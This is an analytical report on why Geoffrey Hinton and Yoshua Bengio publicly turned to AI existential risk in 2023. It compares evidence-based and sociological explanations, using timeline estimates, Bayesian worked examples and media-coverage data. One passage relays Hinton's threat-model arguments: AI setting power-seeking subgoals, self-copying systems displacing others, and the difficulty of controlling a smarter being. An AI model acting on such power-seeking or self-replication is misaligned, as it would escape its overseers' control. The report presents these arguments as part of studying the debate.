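# Why leading AI researchers turned to AI risk in 2023: rational and sociological explanations

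## The public turns of 2023 and what there is to explain

In the first half of 2023, several of the best-known machine learning researchers began to say publicly that advanced artificial intelligence might endanger humanity. The two most prominent, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had spent their careers developing the methods behind the systems that now worried them, and both said they had changed their minds. People have explained the change in two broad ways. One explanation is that the researchers responded to evidence, because large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own, did things the researchers had not expected so soon. The other is that they responded to their surroundings, which in those months included heavy press coverage, worried colleagues and a new audience for warnings.

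Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. The citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) credits them with breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections; a deep one arranges the units in many layers. Large language models are deep neural networks. In early 2023 Hinton was 75, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto with a senior post at Google. Bengio taught at the University of Montreal and directed Mila, the AI institute he had founded there. LeCun taught at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta, the parent company of Facebook.

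The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and wrote about him again four decades later. In a book extract that Fortune (2026) published, he contrasts the "ebullient" advocate of an unfashionable research programme with the "somber sage" who now talks of extinction. This report uses "turn" to mean a researcher's public shift, in or around 2023, from little or no stated concern about catastrophic AI risk to strong stated concern. The gravest danger at issue is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. LeCun remained unpersuaded and made no such turn, though he had won the same prize as Hinton, worked in the same field and could see the same products.

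### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio's reaction was "visceral", according to Time, and he needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust to what he thought it implied. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.

The pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated eight days later. It is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols,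 which outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. They said they were not asking for a pause on AI development in general.

The letter's concerns range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and the loss of control of civilisation. It does not use the word "extinction". A person could therefore sign out of worry about disinformation, human survival, or simply the pace of a commercial race, and readers could not tell which from the signature. Fortune (2023) reported the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of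 signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to the same day.

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that afternoon that Hinton had left and that he regretted his life's work. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company "has acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI ‘godfather’ quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). Two days after his interview with The New York Times appeared, he told a technology conference, "I'm sounding the alarm". By then, more than 27,000 people had signed the pause letter, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

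On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that promotes research on large-scale AI risk, released a one-sentence statement on extinction. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement contains no probability, date or policy. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta did. The center verified each signature by email or personal contact.

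The pause letter commits its signatories to a specific and burdensome demand, but not to any clear view about extinction. The extinction statement expresses such a view and makes no particular demand. The two are easy to confuse because many of the same people signed both within ten weeks. Finding out what a given researcher came to believe that spring requires reading what they wrote as well as what they signed.

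### Four things that can change

A researcher who turned to AI risk in 2023 may have changed their mind about how likely the danger was, how soon it might arrive, or how much priority it deserved, or may only have changed what they said in public. Any of these changes can happen without the others, and newspaper accounts of 2023 seldom distinguish them.

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Hinton plainly reported a change in his credence that machines would become more intelligent than people. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes an interview in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on this. That claim is about ability. Predicting catastrophe requires a further claim, either that people would lose control of such machines or that somebody would use them to do great harm. Hinton did take this further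 step, but in weaker terms. He told a radio host that it was "conceivable" that advanced AI could take over, which "would mean the end of people" (Goodyear, *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*). The word "conceivable" doesn't specify his credence, which could have been 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

Expected timing is the date by which a person thinks machines will match or surpass human abilities. Hinton had once thought it might take up to 50 years for AI to outsmart people, but in May 2023 he tentatively said 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Bengio revised his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence, according to his later essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*.

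A researcher can become much more worried about AI just because she expects it sooner, even if she doesn't think it is any more dangerous than before. Suppose she always puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if human-level AI arrives. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive within twenty years, the risk over that period is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If she later raises that chance to 90 per cent, the risk becomes 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out any harm before human-level AI.) If she had always expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, her estimate of the chance that a catastrophe will ever happen need not have changed.

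Shorter timelines do not always bring concern either. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he, Hinton and LeCun had all shortened their estimates, from decades or more to somewhere between a few years and a couple of decades. This is weaker evidence of LeCun's view than a statement from LeCun would be. If Bengio is right, LeCun shortened his estimate without turning to AI risk. Bengio also told the senators that he and LeCun thought some ingredients of reasoning were still missing, while Hinton believed that researchers probably already had what they needed. Bengio and Hinton, the most alarmed of the three, therefore disagreed on this technical question.

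Priority is how much weight a risk gets relative to other things that deserve attention. Bengio's case shows why it needs separate treatment. Shortly after signing the pause letter, he explained his decision in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He wrote that his opinion had changed and that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. But he focused on the dangers of political manipulation and the concentration of power. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He distanced himself from much of the writing on existential risk and called the shorter-term risks "much more tangible". By July he was listing loss of control among the scenarios that worried him most, and he thought it possible within a few years. Time reported that by late summer he planned to move his own research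 towards technical AI safety. So Bengio's turn took months, and his alarm about existential risk came after he signed the pause letter.

Douglas Hofstadter, the Indiana University cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the usual third example of a turn, but a doubtful one, because he may have held at least part of his worry long before he voiced it publicly in 2023. He had sharply criticized earlier language models. In a June 2023 podcast interview, he said that he had never believed a network that works only in a forward direction could think deeply, and that what had happened since overwhelmed and depressed him. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* reports these remarks, which suggest that he had changed his mind about neural networks. However, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the forum post that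 made the interview widely known, reports that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014.

The signatories of the extinction statement may include further cases. Among them are Andrew Barto, a coauthor of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the standard textbook on deep learning, and David Silver, one of the scientists behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Their signatures establish that they were willing to express concern on 30 May 2023, but not what they had thought a year earlier. A signature need not mark a turn, since Stuart Russell also signed and had published a book in 2019 about the danger of losing control of AI.

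Press reports need care for a similar reason. On 31 May the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio writes that he never said this; he had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful. That leaves two well-attested turns, Hinton's and Bengio's, which both men described in their own words, and a partial one, Hofstadter's.

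### Four questions

Some of the researchers who turned already knew the arguments for concern. Bengio had read Russell's book before publication and, by his own account, had understood its reasoning but still believed that AI research was on a good course. Something other than learning the argument therefore changed his mind. The performance of the new systems may have made its premises look true. Something may also have made the argument harder to set aside, such as hearing it constantly from people he respected.

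In early 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both new evidence about what machines could do and a huge news story. By the time Hinton spoke, Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger had already voiced alarm about AI, and the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called such warnings a "popular pastime". The rational and sociological explanations both predict a cluster of turns in those months, so the timing is almost no help in choosing between them. Cases in which evidence and attention did not coincide would help much more, such as a researcher who saw strong models before the public did, or one whose concern faded when press coverage fell.

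Hinton and Bengio turned to AI risk and LeCun did not, so what the three had in common cannot by itself explain the turn. They shared a prize, long careers in neural networks, and knowledge of GPT-4. LeCun was as able as anybody to judge the new systems, so it is not enough to say that those systems simply proved the danger. He also had plenty of publicity, so publicity alone is not enough either. Both explanations need to add a difference between the three men, perhaps in what they already believed about intelligence, where they worked, or what they stood to lose.

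Researchers can change their minds without saying so, and some apparently did, so the decision to speak publicly also needs explaining. In the preamble to the extinction statement, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* quotes at length, the Center for AI Safety said that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the severest risks, and that the statement should create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Common knowledge here means that everybody knows something and knows that the others know it, so a person who had feared being alone in a view no longer needs to. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" and said that many people had such worries privately. Hendrycks had organised the statement and had an interest in describing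 it this way. If he was right, though, part of what happened in the spring of 2023 was a change in what researchers would say aloud, which can be explained without any evidence about GPT-4.

### Reasons, causes and the symmetry principle

A rational explanation of a belief is based on the evidence and arguments that led the person to it. The belief may still be false, because a person can weigh evidence carefully and be wrong. A sociological explanation is based on social causes such as attention, status, peers, institutions and incentives. It does not imply insincerity, since people whose views shift with those of their colleagues generally believe what they say.

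Rational and sociological explanations can both be true of one person. Hinton gave his age, his change of mind and his wish to speak without considering Google as reasons for resigning. Beliefs can have several causes too. Bengio credits his explanation of why digital minds might outstrip biological ones to a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023. In that case, an argument persuaded him and a respected friend influenced him. But Bengio also told Time that he and Hinton had reached much the same conclusion "without talking to each other", which may well be true of the conclusion even if they later borrowed each other's reasons.

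The two explanations still differ on how much each cause contributed. The rational explanation would be stronger if the researcher would have changed his mind had the same systems appeared in a technical journal, without public excitement, but would not have changed it had the excitement surrounded a much weaker system. The reverse pattern would favour the sociological explanation. If he would not have changed his mind in either case, he needed both the evidence and the attention, and neither alone explains the change.

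In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a symmetry principle that applies to all such comparisons. It requires that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones. Bloor was attacking the practice of explaining the successes of science by reason and its errors by society. A historian who followed that practice would explain Newton's theory of gravitation by his reasoning alone, and his alchemy by the society he lived in. Bloor allowed that causes other than social ones, such as experience, also help to produce belief. He was a relativist about knowledge, but one can use his principle to guard against partiality without being a relativist, because it concerns how to explain a belief and leaves open whether the belief is correct.

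It forbids a very common way of talking about 2023, in which speakers credit their own side with reasons and the other side with motives. People who share Hinton's fears say that he and Bengio looked at GPT-4 and followed the evidence, while LeCun worked for Meta. People who don't share them say that LeCun understands how the systems work, while Hinton and Bengio were swept along by the publicity. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the present harms of AI, dismissed the extinction statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to Popular Science. This may be partly true of company executives, but it fits university professors less obviously. The institute also has a stake, because it wants regulators to attend to present harms. If stakes discredit one party, they have to count against the other as well. Likewise, anyone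 who brings up LeCun's employer should also ask what Hinton and Bengio stood to gain or lose.

The asymmetry can occur even within one person's account of himself. Bengio explains his new concern mostly by what he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 do. He explains his former calm partly by psychology, saying that people want to think well of their work and take comfort in reassuring arguments. He is more even-handed than most, since he allows that biases probably still affect his thinking and asks people on both sides of the debate to look for their own. He also lists reasons for his old view. Human-level AI seemed very far off, and the systems in his own laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. A symmetrical account would take those reasons seriously, and would also ask what besides evidence might have kept him committed to the new view once he had stated it in public.

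## The case that new evidence changed their minds

Before 2023, Bengio and Hinton each had a technical reason for thinking machines would not rival people for a long time. Bengio thought neural networks lacked deliberate reasoning, and Hinton thought the brain was a better learning machine than any computer. Both say language models undermined these beliefs. The rational explanation is most convincing here because the old beliefs were specific enough for a new system to provide evidence against them.

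### Bengio and the missing ingredient

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive "system 1" thinking, such as recognising a face, from slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking, such as doing long division. Bengio believed that deep learning still lacked essential ingredients of system 2. He had argued this in his papers and had been trying to supply those ingredients for almost a decade.

Much of Bengio's former calm seems to have depended on this belief. He writes in his August 2023 essay that he used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away, because networks could not reason properly and nobody knew how to make them do so. He also thought it would probably work quite differently from existing systems, so it seemed hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. In the meantime, he expected people to enjoy the benefits of weaker systems.

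When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found that it sometimes produced incoherent text, which he took as a sign that it was still far from system 2. Over the next month or two, he grew more impressed and concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test", Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written conversation passes for a person's. He calls this completely unexpected. ChatGPT still contradicted itself and got facts wrong, but in most cases it at least appeared to reason. If his account is accurate (he wrote it months later), he began by fitting ChatGPT into his old view and gave that view up only after more experience with it. Someone merely caught up in the excitement would be less likely to start by looking for errors.

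GPT-4 followed in March, and Bengio thought its progress on system 2 was apparent. He also thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental in the design and had simply used more computing power and longer training, or more and better data. This was an inference, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design. But if scale had improved the reasoning, companies could buy further progress, and Bengio could no longer assume that it had to wait for new ideas, which arrive unpredictably.

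He did not conclude that scale alone would be enough to reach human-level AI, but for more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that he thought might close the rest of the gap. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio considers the objection that researchers who overcome one obstacle usually find another behind it. He grants that an unseen obstacle may remain, but answers that companies are spending billions of dollars on the open problems and nobody can be sure they won't solve them within a few years.

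This reasoning led Bengio to his new estimate of 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90 per cent confidence. The FAQ gives the old range as 20 to 100 years rather than "decades to centuries", and the new one as a 95 per cent confidence interval for superhuman AI. The discrepancies suggest that these were rough judgements made without a formal model. But Bengio did have a reason for treating human-level and superhuman AI as almost the same event, and he credits it to Hinton.

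### Hinton's jokes and mortal computers

In Lazarus's *The godfather of AI* (2023), an interview for The Spectator, Hinton attributed his change of mind to PaLM, a Google large language model that could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said, and he concluded that this might be a much better form of intelligence than ours.

Hinton had singled out jokes as hard for computers years before he became alarmed about AI. In an interview from about 2016, Robinson's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that it might be "a very long time" before computers could understand poetry, jokes or satire as well as people. He also thought it would probably be quite a long time before anybody needed to worry about machines taking over. He therefore didn't choose jokes after the fact to justify his alarm.

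A model can explain a joke without understanding jokes nearly as well as people do, and its training data may include many such explanations. Hinton later tried a joke of his own, according to Joshua Rothman's November 2023 New Yorker profile, which Nieman Storyboard reprinted with annotations. He had written a one-line reply to an interview request, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT replied that the line implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the line also implied the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The result astonished him. Because he had written the joke himself, this is better evidence than an explanation of a well-known joke would have been, but he did give a hint, and we can't infer from one success how often the system would fail.

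Hinton's other reason came from his research. In his last few years at Google he was trying to build computers that worked more like brains. Existing AI systems store their connection strengths as numbers. Hinton wanted chips in which the connections would physically have those strengths, as they do in a brain. Such analog chips might run on 30 watts where present systems need a megawatt. But nobody could copy what one chip had learned onto another, because every chip would differ slightly and learn to exploit its own peculiarities. A chip's knowledge would be lost when the chip failed, so Hinton called the approach "mortal computing".

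At the end of 2022, Hinton was still promoting this idea. In a late December post, Benzon (2022) quotes a ZDNET article in which Hinton predicted that future computers would be mortal in this sense. In February 2023, according to Time (2023), he had a "slow eureka moment". He had always supposed that making machines more like the brain would improve them, but now he thought that digital machines might already be better than the brain and merely smaller. He told Lazarus that he had believed the opposite for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the subject.

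### What identical copies can do

The argument behind this reversal starts from how a neural network learns. Its knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. During training, a computer runs the network on an example and measures the error in its output. It then uses a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers, to calculate how changing each weight would affect the error. Finally, it adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

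Because a digital network consists of numbers, many computers can hold identical copies of it and divide the reading among them. Suppose three copies each read a different third of a library. For one weight, the first copy's reading suggests an increase of 0.2, the second's a decrease of 0.1, and the third's an increase of 0.5. All three copies raise that weight by the average, 0.2, and adjust every other weight in the same way. The copies remain identical, and each has learned something from books that only the others have read. Real training runs repeat this step an enormous number of times.

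In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He told the BBC it was as if 10,000 people all automatically knew whatever any one of them learned (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

People can't average their brains, because no two brains have the same wiring, and a change in one of my connections corresponds to nothing in particular in your head. The same would be true of Hinton's mortal computers. A young one would have to learn from an old one by imitating its outputs. The abstract of his Cambridge lecture calls this "a slow and painful process" (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). The process can be more or less efficient. In Hinton's example, an art teacher says that a painting is a Titian but has a surprising amount of Raphael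 in it. The pupil learns more from this than from the painter's name alone, although the teacher is still passing on only a few words at a time.

Bengio puts a number on the difference. Speech, he writes, carries about 39 bits per second, a bit being the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and that each takes up 16 bits, for a total of 16 trillion bits. A person dictating at 39 bits per second would need about 13,000 years to pass them on. A computer link that carried 100 billion bits per second would take 160 seconds. (The size of the model and the speed of the link are illustrative.)

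That comparison exaggerates the advantage. Many of the bits in a model's weights may hold little knowledge, while a short sentence can convey a lot by drawing on what the listener already knows. "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's whole route. Hinton's description of instant sharing also applies only to training. The weights of 2023 chatbots did not normally change during conversations, so what one copy learned from a user did not pass to the others.

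The sharing also compensates for a weakness of networks, which need far more examples than people do. Around 2016, Hinton was hoping for new kinds of network that could learn from much less data. A system that needs to read a thousand times as much as a person, but can read ten thousand times as much, still ends up knowing more. However, it will do less well on subjects that little has been written about.

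Hinton also compared how much brains and networks can store. In May 2023, Brown reports, he told a conference that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but know a thousand times as much as a person. If so, backpropagation may be better than the brain's own learning rule at packing knowledge into connections. He had speculated about this in the interview with Robinson, where he suggested that a trillion weights might be enough to exceed a brain with about a thousand trillion. By 2023, existing systems seemed to support the idea, and he knew of no learning procedure for analog hardware that worked nearly as well on a large scale.

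Bengio concluded from all this that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI "automatically". A machine that used only the principles of human intelligence could still read far more than any human and share what it learned among its copies. It is therefore reasonable to expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI, but "automatically" is too strong, because ten thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician could learn every published theorem and still fail to prove a hard new one.

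Hinton needed further arguments to conclude that digital intelligence is dangerous, and he gave Lazarus several. People will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems more efficient, and gaining power is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. If AI systems could copy themselves, the ones that copied themselves best would displace the others, whether or not they were kind to people. And he could think of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. These arguments don't depend on PaLM, and anybody could have made them decades earlier. Hinton admitted that he had "kind of ignored" the existential threat until then. PaLM and the hardware comparison persuaded him that machines might soon be intelligent enough for the arguments to matter.

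He learned little about danger itself from the new evidence, as his one attempt at a probability shows. He at first declined to give Lazarus a number. When pressed, he said that if there are two possibilities and you understand very little about them, you should say 50 per cent, which he called a very sloppy version of Pascal. That rule would have given the same answer in 2016, when he was not worried, so it can't explain why he changed his mind. The figure is better read as an admission of ignorance than as an estimate he had worked out.

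### How a date changes a risk

Bengio's FAQ contains a formula that helps to separate the question of when from the question of how dangerous. He asks readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming in each case that society does not change its regulations much. P<sub>A</sub> is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company could afford. P<sub>B</sub> is the probability that, if they do, somebody will deliberately give such a system a catastrophic goal. P<sub>C</sub> is the probability that, if they do, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. P<sub>D</sub> is the probability that existing defences will protect us even so. The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

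P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two bad instructions occurs, if they are independent. Only P<sub>A</sub> concerns timing, and the terms after it concern how dangerous the technology would be once it existed. Revising P<sub>A</sub> alone changes the total in the same proportion.

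This example uses invented numbers and considers human-level AI within 20 years, rather than superhuman AI within ten. A researcher thinks that human-level AI, if it arrives, has a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe (a 50 per cent chance of misuse, misalignment or both, multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that defences fail). If using GPT-4 leads her to raise the chance that such AI will arrive within 20 years from 5 to 90 per cent, her estimate of the 20-year risk rises from 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05) to 4.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.05).

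The chances of arrival in this example are close to what Bengio's ranges imply. If his old range of 20 to 100 years was a 90 per cent interval, with the remaining 10 per cent split equally between earlier and later dates, it implied a 5 per cent chance of arrival within 20 years. His new range of 5 to 20 years, read the same way, implies a 95 per cent chance. This is only a reconstruction, because he did not attach a confidence level to the old range, but it shows that a change in timing could explain a very large change in concern.

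It would not do so for everybody. If a researcher puts the chance of catastrophe given human-level AI at one in 100,000, the same change in timing multiplies her 20-year risk by 18 but still leaves it below one in 100,000. She can accept all of Bengio's forecast and remain unworried. The new systems could alarm only people who already gave some weight to the arguments about danger, as Bengio had, at least in principle, since reading Russell's book.

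Bengio also revised his view of the later factors. As his concern grew, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also noticed that someone could easily turn a harmless system to bad ends with a suitable prompt or a little extra training. AutoGPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent able to act on the internet, was an early example. These points bear on P<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>C</sub>. An earlier arrival may also raise the danger, because it leaves less time to develop safety methods. The timing calculation therefore probably understates how much his overall estimate moved.

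It is harder to say whether the evidence justified so large a change in timing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives some idea of how strong the evidence would have to be. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if human-level AI is near than if it is far away. Moving from a credence of 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) to 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) requires a likelihood ratio of 171.

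This is a large update to base on two chatbots. If three surprises were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply, and each would need to be only about five and a half. But Bengio's surprises (fluent language, the appearance of reasoning, and then better reasoning without an obvious new idea) all came from one company's closely related models, so they were far from independent. Either his old estimate was too sceptical or his new one was too confident. The old one may also never have been a considered estimate, since he had little reason to make one for most of his career.

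His practical conclusion would still hold, however, if the revision were smaller. If the researcher in the example had gone only from 5 to 30 per cent, her evidence would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 8, which is much easier to believe. Her 20-year risk would still have risen sixfold, to 1.5 per cent. Bengio's own case for precaution also rests on a modest claim, that even people who disagree with his dates can hardly reject the possibility that he is right.

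### Why not earlier?

Much of the evidence was not new in 2023. In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4 that already wrote fluent prose. Google announced PaLM in 2022. Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out before both. If these were good reasons to worry, it is fair to ask why they had so little effect for so long.

For Russell's book there is a good answer, because his argument is conditional. If people build machines that are more capable than they are and have different goals, they may lose control. Someone can accept this and still do nothing about it if they expect such machines to be far off, which was more or less Bengio's position before he changed his mind about how soon human-level AI would arrive. ChatGPT and GPT-4 removed the assumption that it was far off, though they added nothing to Russell's argument itself.

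GPT-3 is harder to account for, but the same answer explains much of it. Slashdot's *AI Godfather Geoff Hinton* excerpts a November 2020 interview in which Hinton said that deep learning would eventually be able to do everything, but only after "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs". His example was the transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-3 and its successors are based. This view was reasonable at the time, because GPT-3 showed how much a large transformer could do, but nobody could tell from that one system how far the next ones would get without another breakthrough. By March 2023 there were successors to compare it with. The comparison that most impressed Bengio, between ChatGPT's reasoning and GPT-4's, was impossible in 2020. He could also ask ChatGPT his own questions, which is a better test for an expert than reading examples chosen by somebody else.

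The answer doesn't explain why there was no earlier, smaller shift. GPT-3 was at least some evidence that larger models could do more than researchers expected, and someone who weighed it carefully would have become a little more worried in 2020 and a little more again in 2022. But Bengio describes being unworried until ChatGPT and then changing his mind over one winter and spring. He admits to "somehow looking the other way" before that. The evidence gives him good reason for his new view, but it doesn't fully explain why he held the old one for so long.

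Hinton's change of mind is even harder to explain by new evidence, because he had seen more. He told Lazarus that Google had had chatbots "quite a long time ago" and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them. If seeing what the systems could do was enough to cause concern, he should have become concerned well before Bengio, who had to wait for ChatGPT. Yet the two men changed their minds over the same few months. In the ZDNET article of December 2022, the year in which Google announced PaLM, Hinton was still presenting mortal computers as the future. By his own account, he came to fear large digital models only after that, although he could have feared them while still hoping for cheap brain-like chips.

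The rational explanation can still account for Hinton's change of mind if his conclusion depended on both of his reasons. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that in October 2023 he cited the rapid advances in language models together with the ability of digital systems to copy themselves and share information. Neither would have been very alarming alone. Engineers had always been able to copy digital networks, but copies of an incompetent network are no threat. And a network that could explain jokes but had no advantage over the brain might have approached human ability and gone no further. On this reading, PaLM gave Hinton one of the two reasons, and he saw its importance only after his work on analog chips had made him think about the other.

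It is rational to change one's mind by connecting things one already knows. Philosophers of science discuss a similar case as the problem of old evidence. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explains why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for half a century, but its connection with the new theory was a discovery, and physicists rightly counted it in the theory's favour. Hinton could likewise have learned something in February 2023 without seeing a new system that month.

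On this account, Hinton's change of mind is still rational, but its timing is harder to explain. If the evidence didn't have to be new, it could have persuaded him in the summer of 2022 as easily as in February 2023. GPT-4 and the pause letter cannot have started the change, since both came later. ChatGPT could have, and Rothman's profile in Nieman Storyboard reports that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used it. Perhaps it was better than anything he had tried inside Google, but by then everyone around him was also talking about it.

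## The case that salience, media attention and peers changed their minds

Hinton changed his mind when ChatGPT was less than three months old. Sociological explanations start from coincidences of timing like this one. The most plausible ones cite the vividness of a product that millions of people were using, press coverage, or the influence of colleagues who had already spoken out. Each of these causes should have left different evidence.

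### A product that anyone could try

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment they asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or third letter of English words. Most people chose first, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but the letters tested are more common in third place. The heuristic usually works, since common things tend to be easy to remember, but it misleads people when an example is memorable for some other reason. A year later, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the danger more than reading about a fire in the local paper.

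Salience is how readily a possibility comes to mind, regardless of how strong the evidence for it is. ChatGPT made AI's abilities more salient than reading about PaLM had in 2022, because anyone could watch it answer their own questions. In the period after its release, Americans searched for ChatGPT more often than for Taylor Swift, though only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*.

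If salience changed a researcher's mind, we would expect his estimate to rise by more than the evidence warranted, and we would expect him to describe a change in what preoccupied him as well as in what he knew. Bengio's turn has both features. His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive moved further than two chatbots could easily justify. He writes that he understood Russell's argument when he read it but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". By August 2023 he was often thinking of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and on some days he wished he could return to the time before 2023, "when these thoughts did not have a stronghold on my conscious mind".

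Availability could have made Bengio overestimate the danger in 2023, but it could also have made him underestimate it earlier. Before ChatGPT, the AI systems that came most readily to his mind were presumably the incompetent ones in his own laboratory.

Salience explains Hinton's turn less well. He already knew Google's chatbots, so ChatGPT should have shocked him less than it shocked Bengio. One of his two main reasons, that identical copies of a network can average what they have learned, is also hard to picture, and he saw its importance only after years of work on analog chips.

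All this excitement had a real but fairly small effect on the general public. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent mentioned AI. In April 2023, by which time at least 80 per cent had heard of ChatGPT, 12.3 per cent did. That is an increase of 78 per cent (the Observatory gives it as 178), but about seven in eight people still didn't mention AI, which suggests that vividness alone isn't enough to cause alarm about extinction.

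### What the press added

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites for the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. The number that mentioned AI rose from an average of 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although they describe it as tenfold in their abstract. The share of these articles that included language about danger also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. That works out to about 50 such articles a month before the release and 377 after it. Two people independently classified 200 danger-related sentences from each period. Both found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones.

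We can't tell from these figures which way the influence ran. The second six months ended on 31 May 2023, so they include the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Some of the warnings in the sample came from the researchers whose changes of mind we are trying to explain.

Most of the coverage wasn't about extinction either. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the shift to worries about fraud and abuse, although the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled. In Sweden, according to *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), articles about short-term risks increased most from January 2023, articles about long-term risks increased only modestly, and most articles made no central argument about risk. A researcher who took his opinions from the newspapers that winter would have worried more about scams and exam cheating than about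 human survival. Bengio's concern in early April, which centred on political manipulation, fits this pattern better than his concern in July, and Hinton's never fit it closely.

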